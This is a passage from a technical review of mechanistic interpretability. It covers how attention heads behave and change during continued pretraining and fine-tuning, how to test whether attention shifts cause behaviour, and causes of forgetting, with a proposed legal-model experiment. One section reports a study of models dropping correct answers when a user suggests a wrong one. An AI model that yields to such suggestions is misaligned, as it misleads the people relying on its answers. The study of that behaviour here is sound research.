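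$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target tokens}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of targets. With 256 tokens and one target, a head must put about 20% of its attention on B to reach Xu's threshold of 50.

A second way is to measure what the head adds to the prediction. The residual stream is a sum, so a possible next word's score is also a sum of contributions from the model's parts, apart from a normalisation step. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, split each head's contribution further, by the token it came from. For the last position $i$ in the prompt, an earlier token $j$ and a candidate answer $a$, the contribution is

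$$c_j(a) = \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j W_O)\cdot u_a$$

where $u_a$ is the vector the model uses to score that answer. This formula shows why two heads with different attention weights can do the same job. If a head gives a name 20% of its attention and $(v_j W_O)\cdot u_a$ is 5, it adds 1.0 to the answer's score. A head that gives the name 50% of its attention adds the same amount if that product is 2.

The third way is to switch heads off. In a small model that Xu trained to recall a codeword, switching off four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while switching off four others in the same layer made no difference. A copy trained from a different random start also relied on heads in its last two layers, so researchers have to repeat the test for each separately trained model.

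### Heads that copy from the prompt

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short "needle" in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. They watched each head as the model wrote its answer. A head copies a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the one the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

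$$\text{retrieval score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues scored each head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied 3 of 10 tokens scored 0.3. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average reached 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads met that threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

The score depends only on which token gets the most attention, so it can miss large changes. A head's attention to the right needle token could fall from 90% to 45%, and the head would still get full credit if no other token received more. But if the attention sink had 44%, the head would lose credit for that token after a shift of just one percentage point from the needle to the sink.

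Attention heads' retrieval scores in base models had a correlation above 0.8 with their scores in models derived from them. Continued pretraining had extended the context of one derived model, a version of Llama 2 7B, from about 4,000 to 80,000 tokens. This training was meant to improve the handling of longer texts, not to teach a subject. Other derived models had undergone chat fine-tuning.

The correlation between model families was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to different pretraining recipes, but head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so the correlation might be near zero even with identical recipes. The correlation of 0.8 is more informative, but it still leaves room for change, since about a third of the variance in the derived model's scores is unexplained.

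A much larger experiment had similar results. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Tencent's 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B through 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining. Three quarters of the data was long documents, mainly web pages, books, scientific papers and code. The researchers ranked the heads by retrieval score at six checkpoints and compared each checkpoint with the next.

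| Tokens of continued pretraining | Top-30 heads in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | 0.89 |

Two sets of 30 heads chosen at random from the model's 1,024 would share about one head. The number of retrieval heads and their scores also rose, so Liang and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining mostly strengthened heads that already performed retrieval.

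However, the table compares neighbouring checkpoints, and small changes can add up. If every later replacement removed one of the original heads, only 17 of the 30 would remain at the end. The larger early shift may also be due to a change the team made to the model's position encoding at the start to prepare it for longer texts.

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, compared retrieval heads before and after continued pretraining. They trained nine small models on 100 billion tokens each, then continued pretraining on 8 billion tokens of longer text with the same mix of web pages and code. Their averages imply that the nine models had 52 retrieval heads in total before continued pretraining. Afterwards, 51 of these were still retrieval heads, and 14 other heads had become retrieval heads.

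They also repeated the continued pretraining with every query, key, value and output matrix frozen. In the models with the widest heads, the average score on a set of long-text tasks still rose by 7.4 points, and also updating the attention matrices added only another 2.3. In the models with the narrowest heads, the score did not improve with these matrices frozen. Attention weights could still change in the frozen models because training altered the vectors that reached the heads. A model's use of its heads can therefore improve considerably even when their matrices don't change.

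Xu reports one of the few tests in which the source of the text changed. A GPT-2-style model with 144 heads was trained first on FineWeb and then on OpenWebText. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after the second stage, and the share of heads that mainly attended to the first token stayed at 20.1%. But both collections contain English web text, and the second stage covered only about half a billion tokens. By comparison, SaulLM-7B was trained on about 60 times as much text, most of it legal.

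### Heads that recall facts

Copying heads use information in the prompt. To complete "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", a model has to use something it learned in training. Chughtai and colleagues studied such prompts, mostly in Pythia 2.8B, and found three types of head that contribute to the answer. Later work calls them mover, relation and mixture heads:

- A mover head draws on the subject, here "Kobe Bryant", and raises the scores of words connected with him, such as "basketball".
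- A relation head draws on "plays the sport of" and raises the scores of many sports, whoever the subject is.
- A mixture head does both.

These contributions add up, and "basketball" scores highest because both sources raise its score. Some mover heads also raise it by mistake after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where the next word should be a country.

The types depend on what a head contributes to the output, not on its attention weights, although the two usually agree. For one relation, such as the city a person lives in, add up a head's contributions to the correct answers over all prompts and compute

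$$R_h = \left|\frac{\text{total contribution from the subject's tokens}}{\text{total contribution from the relation's tokens}}\right|$$

A head is a mover head if $R_h$ is above 10, a relation head if it is below 0.1, and a mixture head otherwise.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* to follow continued pretraining on new facts. They invented a birth date, city, university major, university and employer for each of 50,000 people, four fifths of them fictional and the rest celebrities. The short biographies written from these details came to 10 million tokens. They trained GPT-2 Small on the biographies for 25 epochs, GPT-2 Medium for 15, TinyLlama for 10 and Phi-1.5 for 7.

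At each checkpoint, they looked for a knowledge circuit, a set of heads, feed-forward layers and connections that can recall the facts nearly as well as the whole model. They estimated how much each connection mattered by replacing the person in the prompt with another, then kept enough of the most important connections to reach over 70% of the whole model's performance. In GPT-2 Small, this took 8,000 of 32,491 connections, or about a quarter.

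In the two GPT-2 models, the share of mover heads rose from almost zero and the share of relation heads fell, mainly in the middle and deeper layers. The share of mixture heads stayed about the same. All three shares then levelled off at about the time the set of connections in the circuit began to settle. Ou and colleagues call this a phase shift from forming the circuit to optimising it. The shift came after 7 passes through the data in GPT-2 Small, 4 in GPT-2 Medium and 1 in each of the other two models. The researchers published the head types only for the GPT-2 models.

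To test whether the new layout mattered, they applied layouts from before and after the shift to the model at every checkpoint. By the end of training, the later layouts were on average 54% better at ranking the right answer among the top ten. They ran this test only in GPT-2 Small, and one of the two earlier layouts came from the start of training, when the model didn't know the facts. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues warn in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that circuits found when a model performs poorly are generally not meaningful, so part of the 54% may come from comparing against a poor starting layout.

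The rise in mover heads doesn't prove that the heads themselves changed. Before training, a fictional person's name carries no information about where they live, so no head can get the right city from it. Suppose a head's matrices and its attention weights on the name and on "lives in the city of" stay the same during training. At first the name contributes 0.01 to the correct city's score and the relation contributes 0.2, so the head counts as a relation head. If the lower layers then learn to add the city to the name's vector, the name's contribution might rise to 3. The head would then count as a mover head, even though it hadn't changed.

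Ou and colleagues favour a different order, in which the deeper heads first learn to extract facts and the lower layers then enrich the information about each person. In their layout test, recall improved only after the phase shift, which supports this order. Plotting the new mover heads' attention to the names throughout training would help distinguish the two explanations.

In another test, they trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of biographies produced in the same way. More than 60% of the circuit's connections changed, although the new text required the same kind of recall. Changes in a circuit's connections aren't good evidence that heads have gained new functions. Without an estimate of how much the circuit-finding method's results vary when the model stays the same, these changes may not even show that the model changed substantially.

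Because the data is synthetic, researchers know exactly what is new, but the data is unlike a professional corpus. The biographies average 77 tokens and consist of unconnected facts in fixed templates, while a legal corpus contains long arguments and definitions that depend on one another. The models have at most 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on the same short texts many times. Far fewer heads might change function in large models trained on 30 billion tokens of varied text.

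### Role changes during ordinary pretraining

Some heads change roles even when the type of text stays the same. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) examined the 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B over the course of ordinary pretraining. For each of 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*, it traced which heads contributed to each word of a sentence stating the fact. General heads contributed throughout the sentence, and entity heads contributed mainly to the subject and answer. Relation-answer heads contributed only to the answers for one type of fact, and answer-specific heads only to the answers for particular facts.

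| Role | Heads after 20 billion tokens | Heads at the end | Chance of keeping the role until the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | 0 | 13 | 45% |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 | 48% |

The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423. More than half of the answer-specific heads lost that role between one checkpoint and the next. Of the heads that lost it, most became inactive on these facts, and most of the rest became relation-answer heads.

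The OLMo-7B checkpoints were usually about 21 billion tokens apart, not much less than the 30 billion tokens of SaulLM-7B's continued pretraining. If a legal model's answer-specific heads changed roles at a rate similar to OLMo-7B's, the legal text might explain little of the change. The comparison is rough because OLMo-7B was still in its main pretraining, where updates are usually larger than in continued pretraining.

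The turnover of answer-specific heads also results partly from how Hakimi and colleagues defined them. A head can qualify by contributing to a single word in the answer to a single fact, so a tiny change in its contribution can make it gain or lose the role. General heads have to contribute across many sentences, which makes their role more stable by definition. Hakimi and colleagues also stress that the answer-specific heads in the last intermediate checkpoint overlapped only 20% with those in the final model, but the final model had trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens.

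Heads in the middle layers changed roles less often than those in early and late layers. Bali and colleagues found that the middle layers were the least alike across separately trained copies of a model. The two findings are compatible, since chance may decide a middle-layer head's role early in training, after which the head tends to keep it.

A function can also survive when a particular head stops performing it. Tigges and colleagues tracked Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the last step, name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. Individual heads gained or lost such functions over time, but the overall method stayed the same. Successor heads, which turn "Thursday" into "Friday" or 11 into 12, weakened later in training, but performance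 on a task that uses them did not fall. A weaker head in an adapted model therefore does not by itself show that the model has lost an ability.

### Old skills and new ones in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning studies suggest why some functions persist and others change. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is where, a task it can already do to some extent. Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama-7B, used roughly the same heads for this task. Two versions of Llama-7B tuned on arithmetic also used these heads but needed additional components to reach their full performance.

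Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, applied narrow fine-tuning on mathematical tasks that the base models did badly, such as extending number sequences. Most heads and feed-forward layers stayed in the circuits, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate. Part of this gap comes from the way changes are counted, because a head counts as unchanged if even one of its connections stays in the circuit. The contrast is still plausible, because a model that already has a skill can strengthen the heads it uses, while one that lacks the skill has to build new connections between heads.

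Comparisons of instruction-tuned models with their base models also find a lot of reuse. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looked for heads that represent the current task in words. In the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, these heads largely overlapped with those in the instruction-tuned versions and affected the output similarly, though the base models had fewer of them for most tasks. Tanwar and colleagues patched activations in fine-tuned medical models and their base models and concluded that matching regions had similar functions.

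Heads don't always keep their functions. *PolyFact* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to recall the same facts in different languages. In the base model, up to half of the heads most important for a particular language were in the first layer. Supervised fine-tuning lowered that share to around 40%, and a reinforcement learning method lowered it to about 20% and spread these heads over roughly the first ten layers. The method for identifying the heads is correlational, so it can't show that the change in where these heads are improved the model's recall.

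SaulLM-7B probably kept most of Mistral 7B's retrieval heads, because Mistral 7B could do copying tasks before any legal training, such as finding the clause that defines "workman" in a statute it had just read. Any reassignment is more likely among heads that help recall law from memory, since recalling what a section of an Act says without seeing it requires stored facts, some of which will be new. The small average shifts in attention that Ho measured fit this account, but his passages didn't test copying or recall.

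Running both types of test on Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B-Base would take fairly little compute. Researchers could hide the same needles in statutes and in ordinary prose and compare each head's retrieval score in the two models. To test recall, they could use legal facts that only SaulLM-7B-Base gets right and measure how much each head attends to the subject and how much it contributes from there. If a head's contribution grew while its attention stayed the same, legal training changed either the information the head passes on or the input it receives from lower layers.

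## How to test whether an attention change affects behaviour

Even if a head in SaulLM-7B gives a legal phrase ten percentage points more attention than the same head in Mistral 7B, the two models' answers could be identical, because a head's effect also depends on its value vectors, which training can change too. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore recommends measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij}\,v_j W_O\|$, instead of $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

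Measuring a head's output doesn't show whether the model's behaviour changes, because later layers may not use that output or may offset it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off single attention layers and found that another layer compensated. To find out whether a shift in attention matters, researchers have to intervene in the model and see whether its output changes.

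### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the common assumption that words with high attention weights are responsible for a model's output. The main models tested were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention step on top. If the assumption held, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is deleted. The average rank correlation between attention weights and these measures was only 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the type of example.

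If attention affects behaviour, changing the attention weights should change the predictions. Jain and Wallace examined a model that attended strongly to "waste" in a negative film review. They found that a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to predictions. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

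Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A model computes its weights with parameters trained alongside the rest of the network. Finding a second possible explanation also doesn't make the first one wrong. On some datasets, attention hardly mattered. For example, on one set of news articles, a model forced to spread its attention evenly scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the normal model.

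Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original models' predictions using different attention weights. They succeeded, but on three of four datasets the new weights were much less informative. They tested this by giving the weights to a simpler model that judged each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.700 with the new weights, 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with uniform weights.

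The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Learned attention contains information about which words matter, but a model can often reach the same prediction with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also warn against treating attention as the one faithful account of a decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for using methods built to identify which words mattered, such as the integrated gradients that Belew applied to LegalBERT.

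For an adapted model, the question is instead whether the change in attention helps cause the change in behaviour. Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is easier to answer here because the base model provides an alternative attention pattern that a trained model actually produces.

### Where attention changes and where it matters

In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared the two directly in narrowly fine-tuned models. They updated all the parameters of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, using two datasets for each task. The training sets had 9,900 to 36,000 examples. They measured the change in each layer's attention by KL divergence, averaged over the heads.

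To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between a model's components. They made a corrupted copy $x'$ of each text $x$, for example by masking the words that revealed a review's sentiment or the answer to a question. A connection from component $u$ to component $v$ then gets the score

$$S_{u\to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\big(a_v(x)-a_v(x')\big)\big]\Big|$$

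The difference in brackets measures how much $v$'s activation changes when $u$ receives the corrupted text. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in that activation affects $\mathcal{L}$, the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one. Their product estimates the effect of corrupting the connection, without a separate run of the model for each connection. Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring connections for each task and added up their scores by layer.

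Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than the attention changes were. On a scale from 0 (everything in one layer) to 1 (an even spread), importance scored 0.40 to 0.74, and attention change scored higher throughout. The layers whose attention changed most were not reliably the most important ones. Li and colleagues call the relationship weak but give no correlation coefficient, so this conclusion is based on plots of the two quantities by layer.

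The attention changes may still have been useful despite the mismatch. A layer's importance includes its feed-forward part, so a layer can matter even if its heads contribute little. The KL divergence also includes attention sinks. More fundamentally, the scores identify the connections a fine-tuned model uses, which may not be the ones whose changes improved it. For example, an induction head could be essential for answering questions both before and after fine-tuning without changing.

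The importance scores also need caution. The models kept at least 90% of their performance when every connection outside the top 400 was set to zero. Feeding corrupted signals through the top 400 reduced performance by 79% to 86%, but doing the same to 400 random connections still reduced it by 44% to 67%. These results are hard to reconcile, because if the top 400 are nearly sufficient, corrupting a random 400 should do little damage. In GPT-2 Small, a random 400 would include only about five of the top 400. Perhaps corrupting a connection disrupts a model more than setting it to zero.

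In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine combinations they tested, the model performed better on the other task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. They did not compare this with freezing an equal number of random components, which might also have helped by limiting how much the model could change.

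Li and colleagues' methods apply to continued pretraining better than their results do. Each of their models learned one task with a known right answer, while a legal model learns to predict billions of tokens of varied text, so different layers may be important. In both kinds of training, how much a layer changed is distinct from how much it matters.

### Four interventions on one head

Consider an invented head that draws on a legal term to raise the score of the correct next word. In the base model, it gives the term 20% of its attention, and a full unit of attention would add 5 to the score, so the head contributes 1.0. After legal training, it gives the term 40%, and a full unit would add 4, so it contributes 1.6. Four interventions in the adapted model would have these effects:

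| Intervention | Attention to the term | Score per unit of attention | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Remove the head | – | – | 0 |
| Patch in the base head's output | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Swap in only the base attention pattern | 0.20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Rewind the head, if its own parameters caused the whole change | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Rewind the head, if lower layers caused the whole change | 0.40 | 4 | 1.6 |

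**Removing the head** shows whether the adapted model relies on it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe two common methods: setting the head's output to zero, or replacing it with the head's average output over a dataset. Using the average is less likely to create activations that don't normally occur in the model. Testing only the adapted model doesn't show whether legal training changed anything, because the head may have been just as important before. Removing the head from both the original and adapted models and comparing the losses is more informative, though a greater loss in the adapted model could still be due to changes elsewhere.

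Two heads may do the same job, so that removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one. Later components may also compensate for a removed head, which makes its contribution look smaller than it is. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such compensation across several models and on ordinary text, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that damage doesn't trigger the compensating components. In four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false, they varied the strength of a key signal and measured how later components responded. Of 81 components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it even in the intact model. Suppose, for example, that a head adds 1.0 to an answer's score and a later component responds by subtracting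 0.4. Removing the head also removes that opposition, so the score falls by only 0.6 rather than the full 1.0 that the head adds.

**Patching** isolates the difference between the two models. In its usual form, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it, researchers run one model on an intact text and on a corrupted one, then repeat the corrupted run with one component's activation taken from the intact run. To compare an adapted model with its base model, they run both on the same text and move a head's output from one to the other. If $B$ is a measure of behaviour, the share of the difference that the patch removes is

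$$R = \frac{B_{\text{adapted}} - B_{\text{patched}}}{B_{\text{adapted}} - B_{\text{base}}}$$

An $R$ of 1 means the patched model behaves like the base model, and 0 means the patch had no effect. Patching base activations into the adapted model tests whether the head's new output is needed for the new behaviour. Patching adapted activations into the base model tests whether that output is enough to produce the behaviour there. Neither test distinguishes a change in attention from a change in the information the head carries.

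A patched model is also a hybrid that nobody trained, so its later layers may receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes such a case in a comparison of base and fine-tuned models. Patching some of a fine-tuned model's layer-12 activations into its base model moved the measured score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. An $R$ well above 1 or below 0 is a warning sign of this problem.

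**Swapping only the attention pattern** is the most direct test of attention. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) separates it from full patching within a single model. Applied to a base and an adapted model, with $\alpha$ for the attention weights and $V$ for the value vectors, the two interventions are

$$\text{pattern swap: } \alpha^{\text{base}}\,V^{\text{adapted}}, \qquad \text{full patch: } \alpha^{\text{base}}\,V^{\text{base}}$$

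Both interventions take place before the output matrix is applied. The pattern swap combines the base model's attention pattern with the adapted model's own value vectors. In the invented example, this lowers the head's contribution more than a full patch does, because legal training had increased the attention and weakened the value vectors.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used pattern swaps to study why models abandon correct answers when a user suggests a wrong one. They compared Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made both models more suggestible. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's suggestibility. Swapping those of six randomly chosen layers moved it less than 30% of the way in each of twenty trials.

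These random sets were a second attempt, and Gupta and colleagues had left out a layer with an important head. In the first attempt, two of the sets for Tulu included that layer and changed suggestibility by 63% to 74%, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. The main test used only 57 questions for one model and 54 for the other, and it concerned a late stage of post-training rather than continued pretraining.

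In Tulu, three heads attended strongly to the letter of the suggested answer, and reinforcement learning increased this attention. Anyone looking for a meaningful shift would probably have picked these heads. But when Gupta and colleagues scaled these heads' attention in one version of the model to match the other, suggestibility did not move towards the other version's level.

**Rewinding a head's parameters** tests whether changes to its own matrices matter, as in Borodin and colleagues' work on mathematics. The head's attention can remain shifted after rewinding if changes in lower layers caused the shift. In three instruction-tuned models, Gupta and colleagues reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the models had switched after a suggestion, by resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the suggestion. But when they copied the base model's query and output matrices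 for six such heads into a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model followed suggestions as often as before. A model can therefore depend heavily on certain heads for a behaviour even if further training of those heads did not affect it.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in instruction-tuned Llama models. Patching activations pointed mainly to heads in the middle layers, while moving parameters into the base model pointed more to individual feed-forward neurons in early layers. In their main example, the important heads attended more to the instruction than they did in the base model, but restoring those heads alone brought back little of the ability. The early neurons had probably changed the attention pattern indirectly, by changing what the heads received.

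### A test for SaulLM-7B

The same logic can show whether the heads whose attention shifted most during legal training contribute to SaulLM-7B's behaviour. As with attention measurements, researchers should choose the heads on one set of texts and report the results on another. If they tested 100 sets of heads that had no real effect on accuracy, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best set would still appear to improve accuracy by about 2.5 points.

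The test could run as follows:

1. Collect statutes, contracts and judgments that are new to both models, and split them into a selection half and a test half. Set aside a third collection of general text for testing.
2. On the selection half, rank the 1,024 heads by the absolute shift in their attention share for marked legal terms between Mistral 7B v0.1 and SaulLM-7B-Base. Take the top 5%, which is 51 heads.
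3. Rewind those heads in SaulLM-7B-Base. Four heads share each set of keys and values, so rewind only the query and output matrices, as Sun and colleagues do for such models.
4. Draw 100 random sets of other heads, with the same number from each layer, and rewind each set in the same way.
5. Measure the loss (the average negative log-probability of the next token) on the legal test half and the general text, before and after each rewinding.

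The random sets of heads should match the tested heads by layer, because a change in an early layer affects everything above it. A second group of random sets should also match the size of the parameter changes, since rewinding heads that changed more undoes more of the training.

The effects will be small. Colombo and colleagues report a median perplexity on legal documents of 9.20 before SaulLM-7B's further training and 8.69 after it, which implies that all of that training lowered the loss by only about 0.057 per token, the logarithm of the ratio. The test therefore needs thousands of documents, and both versions of the model must read the same ones.

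Suppose that rewinding random heads changes either loss by less than 0.002. The table gives four possible results for the 51 selected heads, all with invented numbers:

| Change in legal loss | Change in general loss | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.010 | 0.000 | The changes help with legal text at no measurable general cost |
| 0.000 | −0.010 | The changes hurt general text without helping legal text |
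| +0.010 | −0.010 | The changes trade general performance for legal performance |
| 0.000 | 0.000 | The changes have no detectable effect on either |

In the first and third cases, the changes to the heads' parameters matter for legal text, but attention may not be the reason, because rewinding also restores the output matrices. Swapping in Mistral 7B's attention patterns for the same 51 heads would show whether attention is responsible. If the swap raises the legal loss about as much as rewinding does, the attention shift accounts for most of the benefit. In the second case, rewinding improves the model, so a developer could keep the rewound version after confirming the gain on fresh text.

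The fourth result is the easiest to misread, so researchers should first measure the rewound heads' attention again. If the shift is still there, lower layers or the unchanged keys caused it, and only a pattern swap can test its effect. If the attention returned to its old pattern, the shift probably made little difference on these texts, unless other heads have the same effect. Rewinding the top 10% of heads and then the top 20% would help check for such overlap.

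Both losses could also rise, perhaps because the changes helped with all kinds of text or because the old matrices no longer fit the rest of the adapted model. Moving the 51 heads' adapted matrices into Mistral 7B would help to distinguish these explanations. If Mistral 7B's loss falls, the changes are useful in themselves, but if it rises too, a poor fit is more likely.

Showing that legal text in particular caused the changes would still require a reference run. Average loss can also hide a large effect on a few important words, so the test should report loss separately for defined terms and citations, and accuracy on legal questions that were not used to choose the heads.

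## Whether attention changes cause loss of general ability

No published experiment seems to show that changes in attention make a model forget during continued pretraining. The strongest evidence on forgetting comes from freezing part of a model during training and measuring how much less it forgets. In continued pretraining, such experiments suggest that forgetting comes mainly from changes to the vectors that score each possible next token. In instruction fine-tuning, freezing the attention matrices sometimes prevented much of the forgetting.

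### Measuring forgetting

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measure the model's loss on held-out text before and after training. With $L$ for the loss and $\mathcal{E}$ for a set of general text collections,

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{E}}\big[L_{\text{after}}(d)-L_{\text{before}}(d)\big], \qquad \text{learning} = L_{\text{before}}(\text{new})-L_{\text{after}}(\text{new})$$

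A rise of 0.1 in the loss means that perplexity on general text went up by about 10.5%.

Forgetting has to be considered alongside learning, because a model that doesn't change forgets nothing. When Han and colleagues penalised Qwen2.5-0.5B for departing from the base model's predictions, forgetting fell by about 96%, but learning fell by at least 95%.

A model can also lose general ability without improving in the domain it is trained on. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, continued pretraining Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 62.6 to 60.1, and its score on GSM8K, a maths test, fell from 57.6 to 51.9. After medical training, the MMLU score fell to 59.4, while the score on one medical test hardly changed and the scores on two others fell slightly.

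Average loss can also overstate forgetting. *Domain adapting LLMs*, a blog post on two years of such experiments, describes GPT-2 getting worse at predicting held-out Wikipedia text after further training on Wikipedia articles. Most of the increase in loss came from newlines, punctuation and common function words, which are so frequent that they dominate the average. A legal model that has only learned the line breaks of court opinions could therefore seem to have forgotten ordinary English. Reporting the loss separately for such tokens would reveal this.

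### Freezing part of a model during training

Han and colleagues froze one group of parameters at its base values during training and compared the result with an ordinary run. If freezing the group reduces forgetting from 0.50 to 0.30, the group's causal share is 40%. Unlike restoring a head's base values after training, freezing lets the rest of the model adjust to the unchanged part.

They continued pretraining six models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters each, on 40 million tokens of Korean without replaying general text. They divided each model into input embeddings (the initial token vectors), output embeddings (the vectors that score each possible next token) and the body, which contains the attention and feed-forward parts. They then subdivided these three groups by the typical size of each parameter's gradient, which training uses to update the parameter. The table leaves out the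 smallest model, Pythia-160M, because it collapsed at the learning rate used for the main comparison.

| Frozen parameters | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Output embeddings, small gradients | 31% to 51% | +0.1% to +5.2% |
| Input embeddings, small gradients | −1.5% to +1.4% | −0.5% to +9.0% |
| Body, small gradients | −1.3% to +2.7% | −0.5% to +8.6% |
| Body, large gradients | 26% to 57% | −41% to −1% |

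(Qwen uses one table for both kinds of embedding, so the input row covers only four models. The largest gains in learning come from Pythia-410M, whose results varied a lot between random seeds.)

Han and colleagues conclude that forgetting is concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that are rare in the new corpus. This is the part they could prevent without reducing learning, but it isn't all of the forgetting. In three of the five models, freezing the body parameters with large gradients prevented even more forgetting. It usually prevented much of the learning too, so changes to those parameters probably both store new knowledge and damage old abilities. In OLMo-2-1B, however, it prevented 26% of the forgetting and only 1% of the learning.

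The body results cover attention and the feed-forward layers together. Han and colleagues did not freeze attention separately in continued pretraining, so how much attention contributed in that setting is unknown.

### Why missing words cause forgetting

At every position in the training text, the model raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. If $h$ is the vector from which it predicts, $w_t$ the output embedding of token $t$ and $p_t$ the probability it gave that token, the gradient is

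$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = \text{correct token}]\big)\,h$$

Training raises a token's probability where it is the correct next token and lowers it elsewhere, so it only lowers the probability of tokens that never occur in the corpus. Training on Korean text does this to thousands of English word pieces, and the model then gives them too little probability in English text.

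Each push is tiny, because the model already gives an English word a very low probability in the middle of a Korean sentence. But the usual optimiser, Adam, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. For a gradient $g$ that keeps the same sign, the step is roughly

$$\text{step} \approx \text{learning rate}\times\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

With the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, a gradient of $5\times10^{-8}$ produces 83% of a full step, and one 400 times larger produces nearly 100%. A small but consistent gradient can therefore move an output embedding almost as fast as a large one. This does not happen to input embeddings, because training changes them only when their tokens occur.

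Counting tokens before training gives an estimate of the risk of forgetting. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in general text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. With the Pythia tokenizer, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting in Pythia-410M rose in the same order, from 0.043 to 0.080 to 0.657.

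The jump in forgetting from code to Korean is exaggerated because the Korean run used a higher learning rate. At the same rate, code caused forgetting of 0.325, about half as much as Korean. The measure also ranks corpora only for a given base model. Across ten combinations of model and corpus, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60.

English legal text contains nearly all the common words of ordinary English, so its deficiency is probably much lower than Korean's. The tokens most at risk would be programming symbols, informal spellings and characters from other writing systems, so legal training might in this way hurt code and foreign languages more than everyday English prose. The Wikipedia, StackExchange and GitHub text in SaulLM-7B's training mix should have limited the damage. Running Mistral 7B's tokenizer on a sample of the legal corpus would test this. The cutoff should scale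 with the size of the corpus, since 1,000 occurrences in 40 million tokens corresponds to 750,000 in 30 billion.

If few words are missing, more of the forgetting should come from the body, and attention becomes a more plausible cause.

### Freezing attention in instruction fine-tuning

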